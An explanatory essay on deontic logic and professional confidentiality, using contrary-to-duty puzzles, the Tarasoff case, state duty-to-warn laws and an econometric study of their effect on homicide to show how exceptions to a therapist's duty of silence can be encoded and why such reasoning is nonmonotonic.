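A white fence alone doesn't show whether a cottage's owner has broken the rules. If the cottage is by the sea, rule 3 makes an exception to rule 1 and the owner has done nothing wrong. If it is inland, the owner has complied with rule 2 but violated rule 1, and has to pay any fine for that.

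For the inland owner, rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty rule, which means that it says what ought to be done once another duty has been violated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, Roderick Chisholm was one of the first philosophers to address the puzzle such rules create, in 1963. For the inland cottage, the puzzle goes as follows:

1. Rule 1 yields O¬Fence.
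2. There is a fence, so rule 2 yields O(White ∧ Fence).
3. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. A white fence is a fence, so O Fence.
4. Standard deontic logic does not allow O Fence and O¬Fence together.

The regulations seem consistent, so something has gone wrong. One could reject step 3, but Prakken and Sergot think a ban on killing should imply a ban on killing by strangling. Assigning the two duties to different times doesn't help either, because the owner violates one rule and complies with the other at the same moment, with the same fence.

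Some logicians have therefore treated rule 2 as if it were an exception, so that once there is a fence, the duty to have a white one blocks the duty to have none. This restores consistency, but the inland owner no longer violates the duty to have no fence, so there are no grounds for the fine. Prakken and Sergot object that violating an obligation does not make it inapplicable.

Suppose a code took the American Counseling Association's limit, that only essential information may be revealed, and applied it to every disclosure, so that Conf ∧ Disclose ⇒ O Minimal. A therapist who warns a threatened woman without mentioning the client's divorce breaks no rule, like the seaside owner with a white fence. A therapist who tells the story at dinner, also leaving out the divorce, is like the inland owner with a white fence, because she complies with the rule about how to disclose but still breaks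 the confidentiality rule.

Prakken and Sergot propose attaching a context to each contrary-to-duty obligation. The duty to have a white fence belongs to the context in which there is a fence, and the duty to have no fence holds outside it. They do not allow anyone to infer from the first duty that there ought to be a white fence regardless of context. The authority that made the rules doesn't have to treat the fence as settled, even though an owner can do so when choosing the paint.

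Rules about violations also have to respect other duties. In one example, a rule tells a killer to offer the victim a cigarette first, but a separate rule forbids offering cigarettes. On one reading the two rules conflict, because the ban applies to killers too and a legislator who regulates killings should take account of it. A therapist who has gossiped about a client has a similar problem if she tries to make amends by telling the dinner guests his side of the story. This would reveal more of what he told her, which her earlier breach does not entitle her to do.

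Contrary-to-duty obligations can also conflict with one another. In Prakken and Sergot's example, you should not mention a friend's personal problem in front of him. If you do, you may have reasons both to apologise and to let the matter rest, and you have to weigh them. The therapist might similarly have to decide whether telling the client about her gossip would do him more harm than good. That decision concerns what to do after the breach and has no bearing on whether she should have gossiped.

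### Cancelling a duty and overshadowing it

In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) say that another conditional obligation can cancel a duty by overriding it, while a violation only overshadows it. An overshadowed duty no longer helps much in deciding what to do next, but it is still in force, which is why there is something to punish or apologise for.

*An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (1999) treats the distinction between violations and exceptions as a problem of diagnosis. In its example, a cottage should have no fence, and any fence it does have should be white, but a cottage next to a cliff should have a white fence. If we know only that the cottage has a white fence, the fence could be a violation or an exception. The paper treats it as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the general one. The reason comes from law, where offenders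 should have as few opportunities as possible to pass off what they did as exceptional. On this approach, a therapist's disclosure counts as a breach unless a threat justifies it.

The formal treatment uses two orderings of possible situations, one by how good they are and the other by how normal they are. The rule about cliffs makes clifftop cottages abnormal, and among those cottages a fence is no longer worse than no fence. The rule about white fences leaves the normality ordering unchanged and adds a distinction among bad outcomes, so that for a normal cottage no fence is best, a white fence is worse and a fence of another colour is worst. A single ordering would have to represent both rules in the same way.

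To identify violations, Van der Torre and Tan separate facts that the owner controls, such as the fence and its colour, from facts that the owner doesn't, such as the cliff. Roughly, the owner has violated a duty if a better and equally normal situation was available with the uncontrollable facts unchanged. An inland white fence is a violation because the same cottage would have been better without a fence, while a clifftop white fence is not, because the same cottage would have been worse without one. If the comparison also covered inland cottages, the clifftop owner would be in violation too, because an inland cottage without a fence ranks higher still, and would in effect be blamed for the cliff.

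In the therapist's case, the threat corresponds to the cliff and the disclosure to the fence. If there was no threat, she should have kept quiet, so the gossip is a violation. If there was a threat, her disclosure isn't a violation, even though a harmless client and a silent therapist would have been better. Strictly, this applies only if the exception requires her to disclose rather than merely permitting it, because van der Torre and Tan leave permissions out of their paper.

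*Deontic Defeasible Description Logic*, presented by Casini, Meyer and colleagues in July 2026, ranks expectations separately from norms, but its single ranking of norms covers both violations and exceptions. It treats a situation as exceptional if it cannot occur among the most preferred situations. Killing is therefore exceptional, because a norm forbids it. Being a PhD student with a job is also exceptional, because in the paper's example PhD students may not study part-time unless they work. Both cases get the same label, although the working student has done nothing wrong.

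The system is still useful in the therapist's case, provided the query leaves out *Disclose*, because that is the act under judgement. If the query contains only *Conf*, the system yields a duty of silence, so a therapist who disclosed in that situation has violated that duty. If the query also contains *Threat*, no such duty follows.

The wording of the reparation rule also matters. A drafter might naturally start with Conf ∧ Disclose ⇒ O Apologise. Casini and colleagues' procedure then gives a duty to apologise both to the therapist who gossiped and to the therapist who warned the woman, because both disclosed something confidential. To require apologies only for wrongdoing, the drafter has to make the condition a violation of the duty, or at least a disclosure made when there was neither a threat nor consent. The cottage example has a similar ambiguity. When the cliff rule requires a fence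 of any colour, van der Torre and Tan's system applies the white-fence rule to clifftop cottages only if the white-fence rule comes before the cliff rule.

Not everyone sharply separates exceptions from violations. Governatori and Rotolo (2006) treat a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of normative exception and introduce a logical connective for obligations that repair a violation. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because an obligation to repair a violation presupposes that there was one, so the inland owner could still owe the fine. Prakken and Sergot's objection applies to systems in which the second duty cancels the first.

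### When nothing ranks the duties

In the version with the separate duty to warn, the code contains Conf ⇒ O¬Disclose and Threat ⇒ O Disclose, which conflict when both conditions hold. The facts are the same as under the safety exception, and only the rules differ. If the profession adopted a ranking that put warning first, the conflict would become an exception even though the facts stayed the same.

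The conflict also differs from a violation followed by a duty to repair it. A duty to have no fence and a duty to paint any fence white don't compete, because the owner can comply with both by having no fence. The therapist can't comply with both duties. Van der Torre and Tan give an everyday example of this kind of conflict, in which a window ought to be closed if it rains and open if the sun shines. The two duties conflict when it rains while the sun is shining.

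Logicians disagree about what follows from such a code. Governatori and Rotolo would draw neither conclusion, just as they draw neither when a prohibition conflicts with a permission and the two are unranked. Piazza and Sabatini prefer a credulous reasoner, which forms several internally consistent sets of conclusions and accepts whatever appears in at least one of them. They think a more sceptical reasoner would exclude viable obligations too early. Their reasoner would report both a duty to stay silent and a duty to warn, each from a different set. In van der Torre and Tan's system, every sentence follows from a direct and unresolvable conflict between two obligations, which is a way of rejecting the code.

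Another approach is to drop the principle that obligations cannot conflict, so that both duties hold. Prakken and Sergot prefer to keep the principle and embed the logic in a nonmonotonic one, where a contradiction does not necessarily imply every statement. This allows for real moral dilemmas while still holding that a rational set of norms should not contain them.

What the therapist owes afterwards depends on whether both duties hold or neither does. If both hold, she violates confidentiality by warning the woman, and she may owe the client an apology even though she could have kept his confidence only by violating her duty to warn. If neither holds, she has violated nothing. A program that reports "no obligation" in this case should probably also report why, since a therapist could easily read it as "do as you please".

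### Prima facie duties and what they leave behind

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross who denied that there are permissive norms) described duties that can be overridden differently. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he called an act a prima facie duty if it has some feature that tends to make it a duty, such as being the fulfilment of a promise. The same act may have other features that count against it. One finds the duty proper by comparing all the prima facie duties in the situation to see which is the most pressing.

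Prakken and Sergot illustrate this with someone who has promised to visit a friend for tea, but whose mother then falls ill and needs her shopping done. If helping a parent is more pressing, the promise does not determine what the person should do, but it is still a reason to visit the friend. On their account, the more pressing duty blocks the inference from "this is a prima facie duty" to "this is what I ought to do, all things considered", but the prima facie duty itself remains.

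Van der Torre and Tan distinguish two kinds of overriding. The duty to have no fence is cancelled next to a cliff, so nobody there has even a weak reason to take the fence down. But someone who breaks a promise to prevent a disaster still has a prima facie duty to keep it. It remains open whether the safety exception cancels the duty, as in the cliff case, or only outweighs it, as in the promise case.

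Cancelled and outweighed duties differ in what happens when the reason for the exception disappears. Suppose the client has made a serious threat, but the police have already warned the woman and taken her somewhere safe, and another disclosure would help nobody. If his threat cancelled the duty of confidentiality, the therapist may still talk about it. If another duty merely outweighed confidentiality, that duty no longer applies, and confidentiality should bind the therapist again. Logicians call this reinstatement, and van der Torre and Tan list it as a property of prima facie duties but not of their cancelled duties. Most people would probably want reinstatement here, which is some evidence for the comparison with promises.

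The other difference is that an overridden duty still requires something, which philosophers call a moral remainder. Ross thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should somehow make it up to the person they let down. For the therapist, the remainder likely includes disclosing no more than necessary and telling the client.

The requirement to disclose no more than necessary is weaker evidence of a remainder than it seems. Suppose a therapist's client has talked about the woman he wants to kill, his divorce and his medication. If the police only need to know about the threat, the exception doesn't cover the divorce or the medication. The ordinary duty of confidentiality still applies to those, so a remainder isn't needed to explain why the therapist must keep quiet about them.

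Her duty to tell the client is better evidence. She owes this to him in particular, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning the confidence she did not keep. There was no such confidence in the car park, and a client who consented already knows. But the duty to tell him can give way, for instance if a warning would help him find the woman before the police do. The duty also doesn't show that she wronged him, because a person can owe someone an explanation for an entirely justified act.

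### Writing the duty out in full

Someone who doubts that there are remainders can say that the original duty was badly stated. In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed that we can often deal with a conflict by making a norm more specific, adding clauses about who should do what, when, how and to whom, instead of weighing it against another norm. The therapist's duty might become a duty not to disclose what a client says in confidence, except as far as necessary to prevent serious harm, and then to tell the client if it is safe to do so.

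If this is what the duty always was, a therapist who warns the woman and tells the client has fulfilled it completely. Nothing has overridden the duty, so no residual obligation remains. The therapist may still regret that the client was so dangerous, but only as one regrets an illness.

The usual objection to writing every exception into a rule is that the full rule leaves out the reasons for them. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker may do this, but should compensate the owner afterwards. A defender of full specification can say that the rule forbids using other people's property without their consent unless your life depends on it, and requires you to pay for it if you do. This gives the right answer, but the reason for requiring payment seems to be that the furniture still belonged to the owner.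 Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar objection about rights, arguing that if we can list all the exceptions to a right only after deciding what people may do in each case, the finished right can't explain those decisions.

This objection seems stronger as philosophy than as advice to a programmer. The fully specified duty and the prima facie duty can lead to the same instructions if someone writes the duty to tell the client as a separate rule whose conditions include *Conf*, *Threat* and *Disclose*. If the program only withdraws O¬Disclose when *Threat* is added to its facts, it will not generate an instruction for the therapist to inform the client, even if Ross was right that she should.

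## Exceptions that allow disclosure and exceptions that require it

"Confidentiality yields to safety" could mean that a therapist may disclose a client's threat, that she must disclose it, or only that her duty of confidentiality no longer applies. In the notation used so far, these are three different rules:

- **Permission:** Threat ⇒ P Disclose
- **Requirement:** Threat ⇒ O Disclose
- **Inapplicability:** Conf ⇒ O¬Disclose, unless Threat

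When there is a threat, the inapplicability rule leaves the therapist with only a weak permission to disclose. Laws and professional codes contain all three kinds of exception, and often only the verb distinguishes them.

### Five texts compared

The main American rule on health information is a regulation under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its current wording is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. For lawyers, the American Bar Association publishes a model rule of confidentiality, which states adopt with changes. ANA's *Rule 1.6* (2024) reproduces the model rule. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002, last amended in 2016) covers psychologists, and the General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others* covers doctors in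 the United Kingdom. The table lists these alongside the American Counseling Association's revision text.

| Text | Verb | Trigger | Recipients | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA regulation | may | Good-faith belief that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat | People reasonably able to prevent or lessen it, including its target | What is necessary |
| Bar association's model rule | may | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm | None named | What the lawyer reasonably believes necessary |
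| American Psychological Association | only as the law mandates or permits | Need to protect the client, the psychologist or others from harm | None named | What is germane to the purpose |
| American Counseling Association | duty "does not apply" | Serious and foreseeable harm | None named | Essential information |
| General Medical Council | may, should or must | Risk of death or serious harm to others that outweighs confidentiality | An appropriate person or authority | The minimum necessary |

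Imminence is probably the most important trigger, and only the HIPAA regulation requires it. The bar association dropped the requirement from its rule, and FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* illustrates the change with a company that has spilled plutonium and will do nothing about it. The plutonium might take years to kill anyone, so the old rule barred the company's lawyer from disclosing the spill, which the new rule permits. The official comment on the rule, quoted by the Oregon State Bar, gives the example of a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may report the discharge if there is a present and substantial risk to people who drink the water.

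In *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, the federal health department (HHS) states that its enforcement office would not second-guess a professional's good-faith belief that a threat was serious and imminent. The HIPAA regulation also presumes good faith if the belief rests on actual knowledge or on a credible report from someone who appears to know.

The HIPAA permission is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only disclosures that are consistent with other applicable law and with professional ethics. If state law forbids the therapist's disclosure, the federal permission does not cover it, whereas Rex's permission to hunt on Saturdays remained in force despite the Minister's ban.

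The same HIPAA paragraph also permits providers to help the police catch someone who has admitted taking part in a violent crime. This exception to confidentiality has its own exception, for admissions the person made in therapy or while asking for it. If the client confesses to an old assault during a session, his therapist cannot rely on this permission to report it, although she may still disclose his plan to kill someone next week.

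The psychologists' code allows disclosure without consent only where the law mandates or permits it. The same sentence therefore gives a psychologist a duty in one state and a choice in another, so an encoder also needs the state's law. In the American Psychological Association's draft revision of the code, only the standards, and not the more general principles, provide a basis for enforcement, so an encoder should treat only the standards as binding rules.

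The British guidance uses three verbs for different stages of one decision. A doctor "may" disclose if the public interest justifies it. To decide whether it does, the doctor "must" weigh six considerations, including harm to the patient, damage to trust in doctors generally, and whether something less intrusive would work. A doctor who concludes that the risk outweighs confidentiality "should" then disclose promptly. The permission therefore leaves little choice, because a doctor who judges that disclosure is justified should also disclose. Where a statute or court order requires disclosure, the guidance uses "must".

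The guidance also separates threats to the patient from threats to others, which the running example has treated as one case. If an adult patient with the capacity to decide refuses disclosure, the doctor should usually respect the refusal, even if it leaves the patient at risk of death, as long as nobody else is in danger. Encoding this requires splitting *Threat* into two atoms, one for each case.

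### The Tarasoff case

The requirement to act on a client's threat comes largely from one lawsuit. According to the complaint, a Berkeley student named Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, in the summer of 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a hospital. Officers detained him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered the therapy notes destroyed, and told staff not to have Poddar committed. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents when Poddar killed her on October 27.

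Her parents sued. The Supreme Court of California first ruled in 1974 that therapists have a duty to warn, then reheard the case and replaced that duty with a broader one. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), four of the seven judges held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, reasonable care might mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking some other step.

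The court decided that the parents could amend their complaint and sue over the failure to warn, but that the therapists were immune from suit over the failure to confine Poddar. It did not find that the therapists had been negligent. Moore had notified the police, so under the ruling, telling the police may not be enough.

All three forms of the exception appear in the majority's reasoning. Under an inapplicability rule already in California's Evidence Code, a patient's communications lose their legal privilege, meaning their protection from use in court, if the patient is dangerous and disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger. The medical profession's 1957 principles forbade physicians to reveal confidences unless the law required it or the welfare of the individual or the community made it necessary, which the court read as allowing disclosure. Neither text required a therapist to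 warn anyone. The court added that requirement after weighing the interest in confidential treatment against the interest in safety from violent assault.

The Supreme Court of California also limited what the therapist may reveal. She must not disclose a confidence unless this is necessary to avert danger to others, and then she must do it discreetly and preserve as much of the patient's privacy as she can. The majority denied that such a disclosure is a breach of trust, and so sided with those who think a patient has no complaint when his therapist justifiably warns someone.

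Professional associations had told the court that psychiatrists' predictions of violence are more often wrong than right. The majority replied that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because other warnings might save lives. Justice Mosk agreed with the result but gave more weight to the unreliability of predictions. He accepted the claim only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, and he rejected liability for failing to predict one. He also doubted that the law should require more than a call to the police.

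Justice Clark dissented, joined by Justice McComb. He thought the ruling would cripple psychotherapy, because patients rely on psychiatrists' reputation for keeping confidences. He also argued that a California statute on mental health treatment had prohibited the therapists from warning Tarasoff. If he was right, the therapists now faced liability for not doing something the law had forbidden. The majority replied that the statute did not cover Poddar's treatment.

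### How the states divided

The decision binds only California, and other states went their own ways. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, classified the fifty states and the District of Columbia like this:

| Rule for therapists | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Must warn or protect, under a statute | 23 | California, Arizona, Ohio |
| Must warn or protect, under court decisions | 11 | Pennsylvania, Wisconsin |
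| May disclose | 11 | Texas, Florida, Connecticut |
| No guidance | 6 | Kansas, Nevada, Maine |

A 2002 review found 27 states with a mandatory duty, while the 2012 review that Johnson and colleagues relied on found 33. Part of the disagreement concerns states such as Alabama and Georgia, whose courts had said they were prepared to follow *Tarasoff* if a suitable case came up. Someone encoding Alabama's law would have to decide whether to treat a court's stated willingness to adopt a norm as a norm.

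Mandatory rules often have narrower triggers than the Californian decision. According to PsychiatryOnline, a therapist in a mandatory state typically has to warn only if a patient makes a specific threat of physical harm against an identifiable victim and has the intent and ability to carry it out. But courts sometimes go further than the statute. Johnson and colleagues report that Utah's supreme court extended the duty from threats that therapists know about to those they should know about. New Hampshire's supreme court held that a therapist who fully complies with the statute can still face a claim under the common law, which comes from judges' decisions.

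In a permissive state, a therapist whose client threatens someone can lawfully warn the victim, the police or both. She can also carry on with the therapy, change it to contain the threat, or see whether there are grounds for committing him. The statutes protect her from liability for breaching confidentiality if she discloses, but don't necessarily protect her if she stays silent and the client hurts someone. In *Almonte v. New York Medical College*, a federal court applying the law of Connecticut, a permissive state, held that a psychiatrist might have had a common-law duty to act on a trainee's disclosure of his own paedophilia. So a permissive statute need not give the therapist a liberty in the Kelsenian sense.

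Therapists in the six jurisdictions without guidance risk being sued by a client if they disclose and by a victim if they don't. In practice, plaintiffs rarely win. Johnson and colleagues cite an analysis of 70 appellate cases between 1985 and 2006 in which courts ruled for the defendant 46 times and for the plaintiff six times, and sent 17 cases back to lower courts.

In January 2013, after mass shootings in Colorado and Connecticut, New York enacted a law that the National Conference of State Legislatures describes as moving the state from a permissive to a mandatory duty to report patients who may be dangerous. The law also protects therapists from civil and criminal liability for not reporting, if they act in good faith. Whether reporting is now required depends partly on one's theory of law. The wording is mandatory, but on Kelsen's view a legal duty depends on a sanction, so a therapist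 who decides in good faith not to report is in much the same position as before.

Legislators are still adjusting the New York duty. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A05636* (2025) records a bill on therapists' reports of threats, introduced in February 2025. It also lists a related proposal to exempt police officers in treatment from mandatory reporting unless their condition impairs their ability to do their jobs. This proposal would add an exception to a requirement that is already an exception to confidentiality. In January 2026, PLUS (2026), an association for the liability insurance industry, still described the states' responses to *Tarasoff* as uneven.

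### What changes when "may" becomes "shall"

Lawyers' confidentiality rules provide the cleanest pair of exceptions to encode, because the same trigger permits disclosure in one rule and requires it in another. The model rule says a lawyer "may" reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, while the Illinois rule says the lawyer "shall" reveal it, according to ISBA's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires disclosure to prevent death or serious injury and permits it for other purposes.

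Suppose the client tells his lawyer, not his therapist, that he is going to kill the woman. Let *Harm* mean that death or substantial bodily harm is reasonably certain and that the lawyer reasonably believes disclosure is necessary to prevent it. Both rules contain Conf ⇒ O¬Disclose. The exceptions are:

- Model rule: Harm ⇒ P Disclose
- Illinois: Harm ⇒ O Disclose

The table below shows the answers when *Conf* and *Harm* are the facts, assuming that each exception prevails over the general duty when both apply. The last column shows an inapplicability clause with the same trigger, for comparison.

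| Question | "May reveal" | "Shall reveal" | "Duty does not apply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is disclosure weakly permitted? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it strongly permitted? | yes | yes, because it is required | no |
| Is silence weakly permitted? | yes | no | yes |
| Does a silent lawyer violate the rule? | no | yes | no |
| Would a law firm's ban on all disclosures conflict with the text? | yes | yes | no |

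In the top row, all three encodings give the same answer to "May I disclose this?", which is the natural question to ask. A programmer who encoded the Illinois rule with P by mistake, and tested the program with only that question, would not notice the error. Asking whether the lawyer may keep quiet would reveal it.

The verb also affects what lawyers have to ask. An Illinois lawyer whose client could not stop using heroin, in violation of his bond conditions, asked the ISBA whether he must tell the court in order to prevent the client's death or serious injury. Under the model rule, no lawyer would have to ask whether disclosure is required, because the rule at most permits it.

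Both rules apply "to the extent" that disclosure is necessary, but this limit also works differently in each. Under the permissive rule, it sets only a maximum, so a lawyer who reveals less than necessary, or nothing, has complied. Under the mandatory rule, it sets a minimum as well. The lawyer must reveal the threat but must still keep quiet about the client's divorce, so a single atom *Disclose* can't represent the rule, which needs at least one atom for the necessary information and another for the rest.

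*Tarasoff* needs yet another form. The earlier encoding of it as Threat ⇒ O Disclose is too strong, because the court required reasonable care and listed warnings among several ways to take it. A closer version is:

Danger ⇒ O(Warn ∨ Police ∨ Other)

where *Other* stands for any other step that would reasonably protect the victim. In standard deontic logic, a duty to do one of three things doesn't imply a duty to do any particular one of them. If the client agrees to enter hospital and this removes the danger, the therapist has fulfilled her duty without telling the victim or the police. Disclosure to them is then unnecessary, so confidentiality still forbids it. If nothing but a warning would protect the woman, the therapist has to warn her. The same rule can therefore require disclosure in one case of serious danger and leave it forbidden in another.

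*Danger* also differs from the HIPAA trigger in that it can hold even if the therapist doesn't believe it does. A careless therapist who never notices the danger has no good-faith belief that disclosure is necessary, so the HIPAA exception for threats doesn't apply to her. The Californian duty still applies if a competent colleague would have noticed the danger. A program that receives only the therapist's own assessment as input could never alert her to a duty she had overlooked in this way.

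### The argument that exceptions defeat themselves

Clark's objection has nothing to do with how the rule is written. Exceptions to confidentiality may make people less safe, because they change what clients are willing to say. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. People with violent thoughts confide in therapists partly because they expect secrecy.
2. If they learn that therapists disclose threats, some will avoid therapy and others will leave out the violent thoughts.
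3. A therapist cannot treat, or warn anyone about, a danger she has not heard of.
4. So the exception prevents some violence through warnings and causes some by discouraging treatment, and the harm may exceed the benefit.

There is a variant of the second step in which therapists, fearing lawsuits, turn away the patients who most need treatment.

In a 1986 article, the Chilean physician and ethicist Michael Kottow defended medical confidentiality as an absolute obligation. He argued that a breach does definite harm to the patient and to trust in medicine, while the harm it is supposed to prevent is only possible. He also thought that even a limited exception undermines confidentiality for everyone, because patients who know that the doctor might decide to tell have no assurance left. He added that societies already accept similar risks when they let priests and lawyers keep secrets. The comparison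 with lawyers is now weak at least in Illinois and North Dakota, where lawyers must disclose a client's confidences when they reasonably believe it necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

The argument depends on its second step, which is an empirical claim. The exception does little harm if almost nobody changes what they tell a therapist. But if many people do, therapists' notes will record *Threat* as false more often than it actually is, and even a perfectly encoded rule will rarely fire. The majority in *Tarasoff* called the harm to patients from such warnings uncertain and conjectural, which was fair in 1976.

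Surveys of therapists give the argument some support. The economist Griffin Edwards collected several in his 2011 dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*. In a 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60 percent thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards notes that therapists have a reason to exaggerate, since the law increases their liability. The surveys also measure what therapists believe about patients, and therapists can't easily count the people who never made an appointment.

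### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

In *Doing Their Duty*, Griffin Edwards (2014) estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raise the homicide rate by 5 percent, or about 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people. If he is right, laws meant to protect potential victims have led to many additional deaths.

The dissertation version shows how he arrived at this. States adopted their laws at different times, so he could compare how homicide changed within a state after it adopted one with how it changed over the same years in states that had not. His data ran from 1981 to 2003. In simplified notation, for state *i* in year *t*, the model was:

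ln(homicide rate)ᵢₜ = α·Mandatoryᵢₜ + γ·Discretionaryᵢₜ + βXᵢₜ + sᵢ + yₜ + eᵢₜ

*Mandatory* and *Discretionary* are 1 when the state has that kind of law and 0 otherwise. The term sᵢ accounts for anything about a state that stays constant, and yₜ for anything that affects the whole country in a given year. X contains other influences, such as unemployment, police spending, cocaine use and other crime, and e is the unexplained remainder. The main models also include a separate trend for each state. The coefficient α is approximately the proportional change in homicide associated with a mandatory law.

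Using homicide counts from death certificates, he estimated α at 0.058 (standard error 0.030), or 0.045 (standard error 0.019) when he counted each law from its first full year. He also looked only at killings by people who were not strangers to the victim, since a therapist can usually warn only a victim she can identify. The estimates for these killings were about twice as large, at 0.123 and 0.095, which we would expect if the laws were responsible.

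For permissive laws, the estimated effect on homicide was close to zero, at 0.004, but the standard error was 0.053. The data are compatible with permissive laws lowering homicide by about 10 percent or raising it by about 11 percent, a range that easily includes the estimate for mandatory laws. So the study provides some evidence that mandatory laws do harm, but hardly any on whether permissive laws are better. Edwards nonetheless recommended that states switch to a discretionary duty or none.

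The data don't show whether patients avoided therapy or held back their violent thoughts, so this explanation for the rise in homicides is a guess. The rise is also rather large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 percent of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, a 5 percent rise in all homicides would mean that killings by this group rose by about half, unless much of the increase came from people who stayed out of treatment altogether.

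The dissertation also covers four states whose courts had only indicated that they would probably adopt the duty. Non-stranger homicides in those states were lower after the ruling, by an estimated 0.177 on the same logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.075. Four states are too few to show that this kind of signal from a court reduces homicides. But the estimate is larger in magnitude than the dissertation's main estimate and has the opposite sign, which suggests that something other than the laws may be affecting these rates.

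The checks on the result are mixed. Edwards tested whether the laws also appeared to affect car theft, larceny and robbery, which they shouldn't, and found no more statistically significant effects than chance would produce. He ran the same test on manslaughter, but the dissertation's main manslaughter table repeats nearly all the figures from the homicide table, apparently by mistake, so it can't be used as a check. The method can also distort the estimate if a law's effect grows or fades over the years, because states that adopted early become part of the comparison group for those that adopted later.

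No one appears to have replied to the published article or re-analyzed it, which is surprising for a claim that a well-known legal doctrine raises homicide by 5 percent. Until someone repeats the work with newer methods, it seems reasonable to treat the result as a warning about mandatory rules, not as a settled estimate of the harm they cause.

It also doesn't test Kottow's position, because the comparison states didn't have absolute confidentiality. They had no duty-to-warn law, but therapists there still belonged to professions whose codes allowed some disclosures. Testing his view would require a place where therapists never disclose anything clients tell them, and clients know it.

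How a therapist discloses may matter as well as whether she does. Johnson and colleagues cite data in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand reported that it helped the relationship or had no effect, while those who had not discussed it said it damaged the relationship. These are again therapists' own accounts, and patients willing to discuss a warning may be easier to keep in treatment. Still, Johnson and colleagues recommend telling the patient first where possible and asking whether he meant the threat, which could also reveal that no warning is needed.

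## Why exceptions make reasoning nonmonotonic

Whether an exception says that the therapist may disclose a threat or that she shall, it first has to free her from her duty of silence. Classical logic can't do this, because new premises never remove its conclusions. Logicians call this property monotonicity:

If A ⊢ x and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ x

A and B are sets of premises, x is a statement, and ⊢ means "has as a consequence". A statement x follows from A if x is true in every possible situation where all of A is true. The property holds because adding the premises in B can only rule out some of those situations, and x is still true in the rest.

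Classical logic is monotonic, so adding a fact never removes a conclusion, whether or not the fact is relevant. *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?* (Maranhão 2006) gives the example of a code that forbids a killing. Under classical logic, the code still forbids it once we add that the killer acted in self-defence, just as it does if we add that he wore glasses.

### Where the contradiction comes from

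Suppose we read the arrows in the therapist's two rules as the ordinary "if … then" of classical logic, written →. While the client has only confided in her, everything works:

1. Conf → O¬Disclose (the confidentiality rule)
2. Threat → P Disclose (the safety exception)
3. Conf (a fact)
4. O¬Disclose (from 1 and 3)

Then he makes a threat:

5. Threat (a new fact)
6. P Disclose (from 2 and 5)
7. ¬O¬Disclose (from 6, by the textbook definition of permission)

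Lines 1 and 3 are still premises, so line 4 still follows, and it contradicts line 7. The contradiction implies every other statement, including that there is a duty to sell the client's file.

A problem arises even before the client makes the threat. Given line 4, a threat would lead to a contradiction, so it follows in classical logic that there is no threat. A program that reasoned this way would infer that a client is harmless from the fact that he spoke in confidence, which a code of ethics shouldn't be able to prove.

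We could attribute the contradiction to the definition of permission used in line 7. In a logic that Alchourrón developed, O and P only describe which norms a code contains, so lines 4 and 6 are compatible. The code then regulates disclosure inconsistently, but it doesn't imply every statement. However, line 4 still holds, so the therapist still has the duty that the exception was supposed to remove.

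Another option is to keep the definition and make the norms weaker than logical laws. Yu and Lu (2024) do this in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, which describes a system for designers of autonomous vehicles. The system treats logical rules as strict and norms as defeasible. Two norms with contradictory conclusions produce two arguments that attack each other, and priorities can decide between them.

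What the therapist needs is a weaker relation than ⊢, usually written |~, with these two properties:

- Conf |~ O¬Disclose
- It is not the case that Conf, Threat |~ O¬Disclose

In both lines, the two rules are in the background. Such a relation is nonmonotonic.

### Strengthening a rule's condition

Monotonicity has a counterpart for single rules. In classical logic, we can always add to a rule's condition:

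(a → O b) implies (a ∧ c → O b)

The inference that logicians call strengthening the antecedent turns "if he spoke in confidence, keep quiet" into "if he spoke in confidence and has threatened to kill someone, keep quiet". The safety exception has to block this inference.

Giving up strengthening altogether would block too many inferences. The therapist should still be able to infer that she has a duty of silence towards a left-handed client. Alchourrón made a similar complaint about Bengt Hansson's logic of conditional obligation, which drops strengthening. Suppose killers ought to be punished and minors ought not to be. Alchourrón pointed out that in Hansson's logic it doesn't follow that adult killers ought to be punished, although anyone who accepted both rules would presumably think so.

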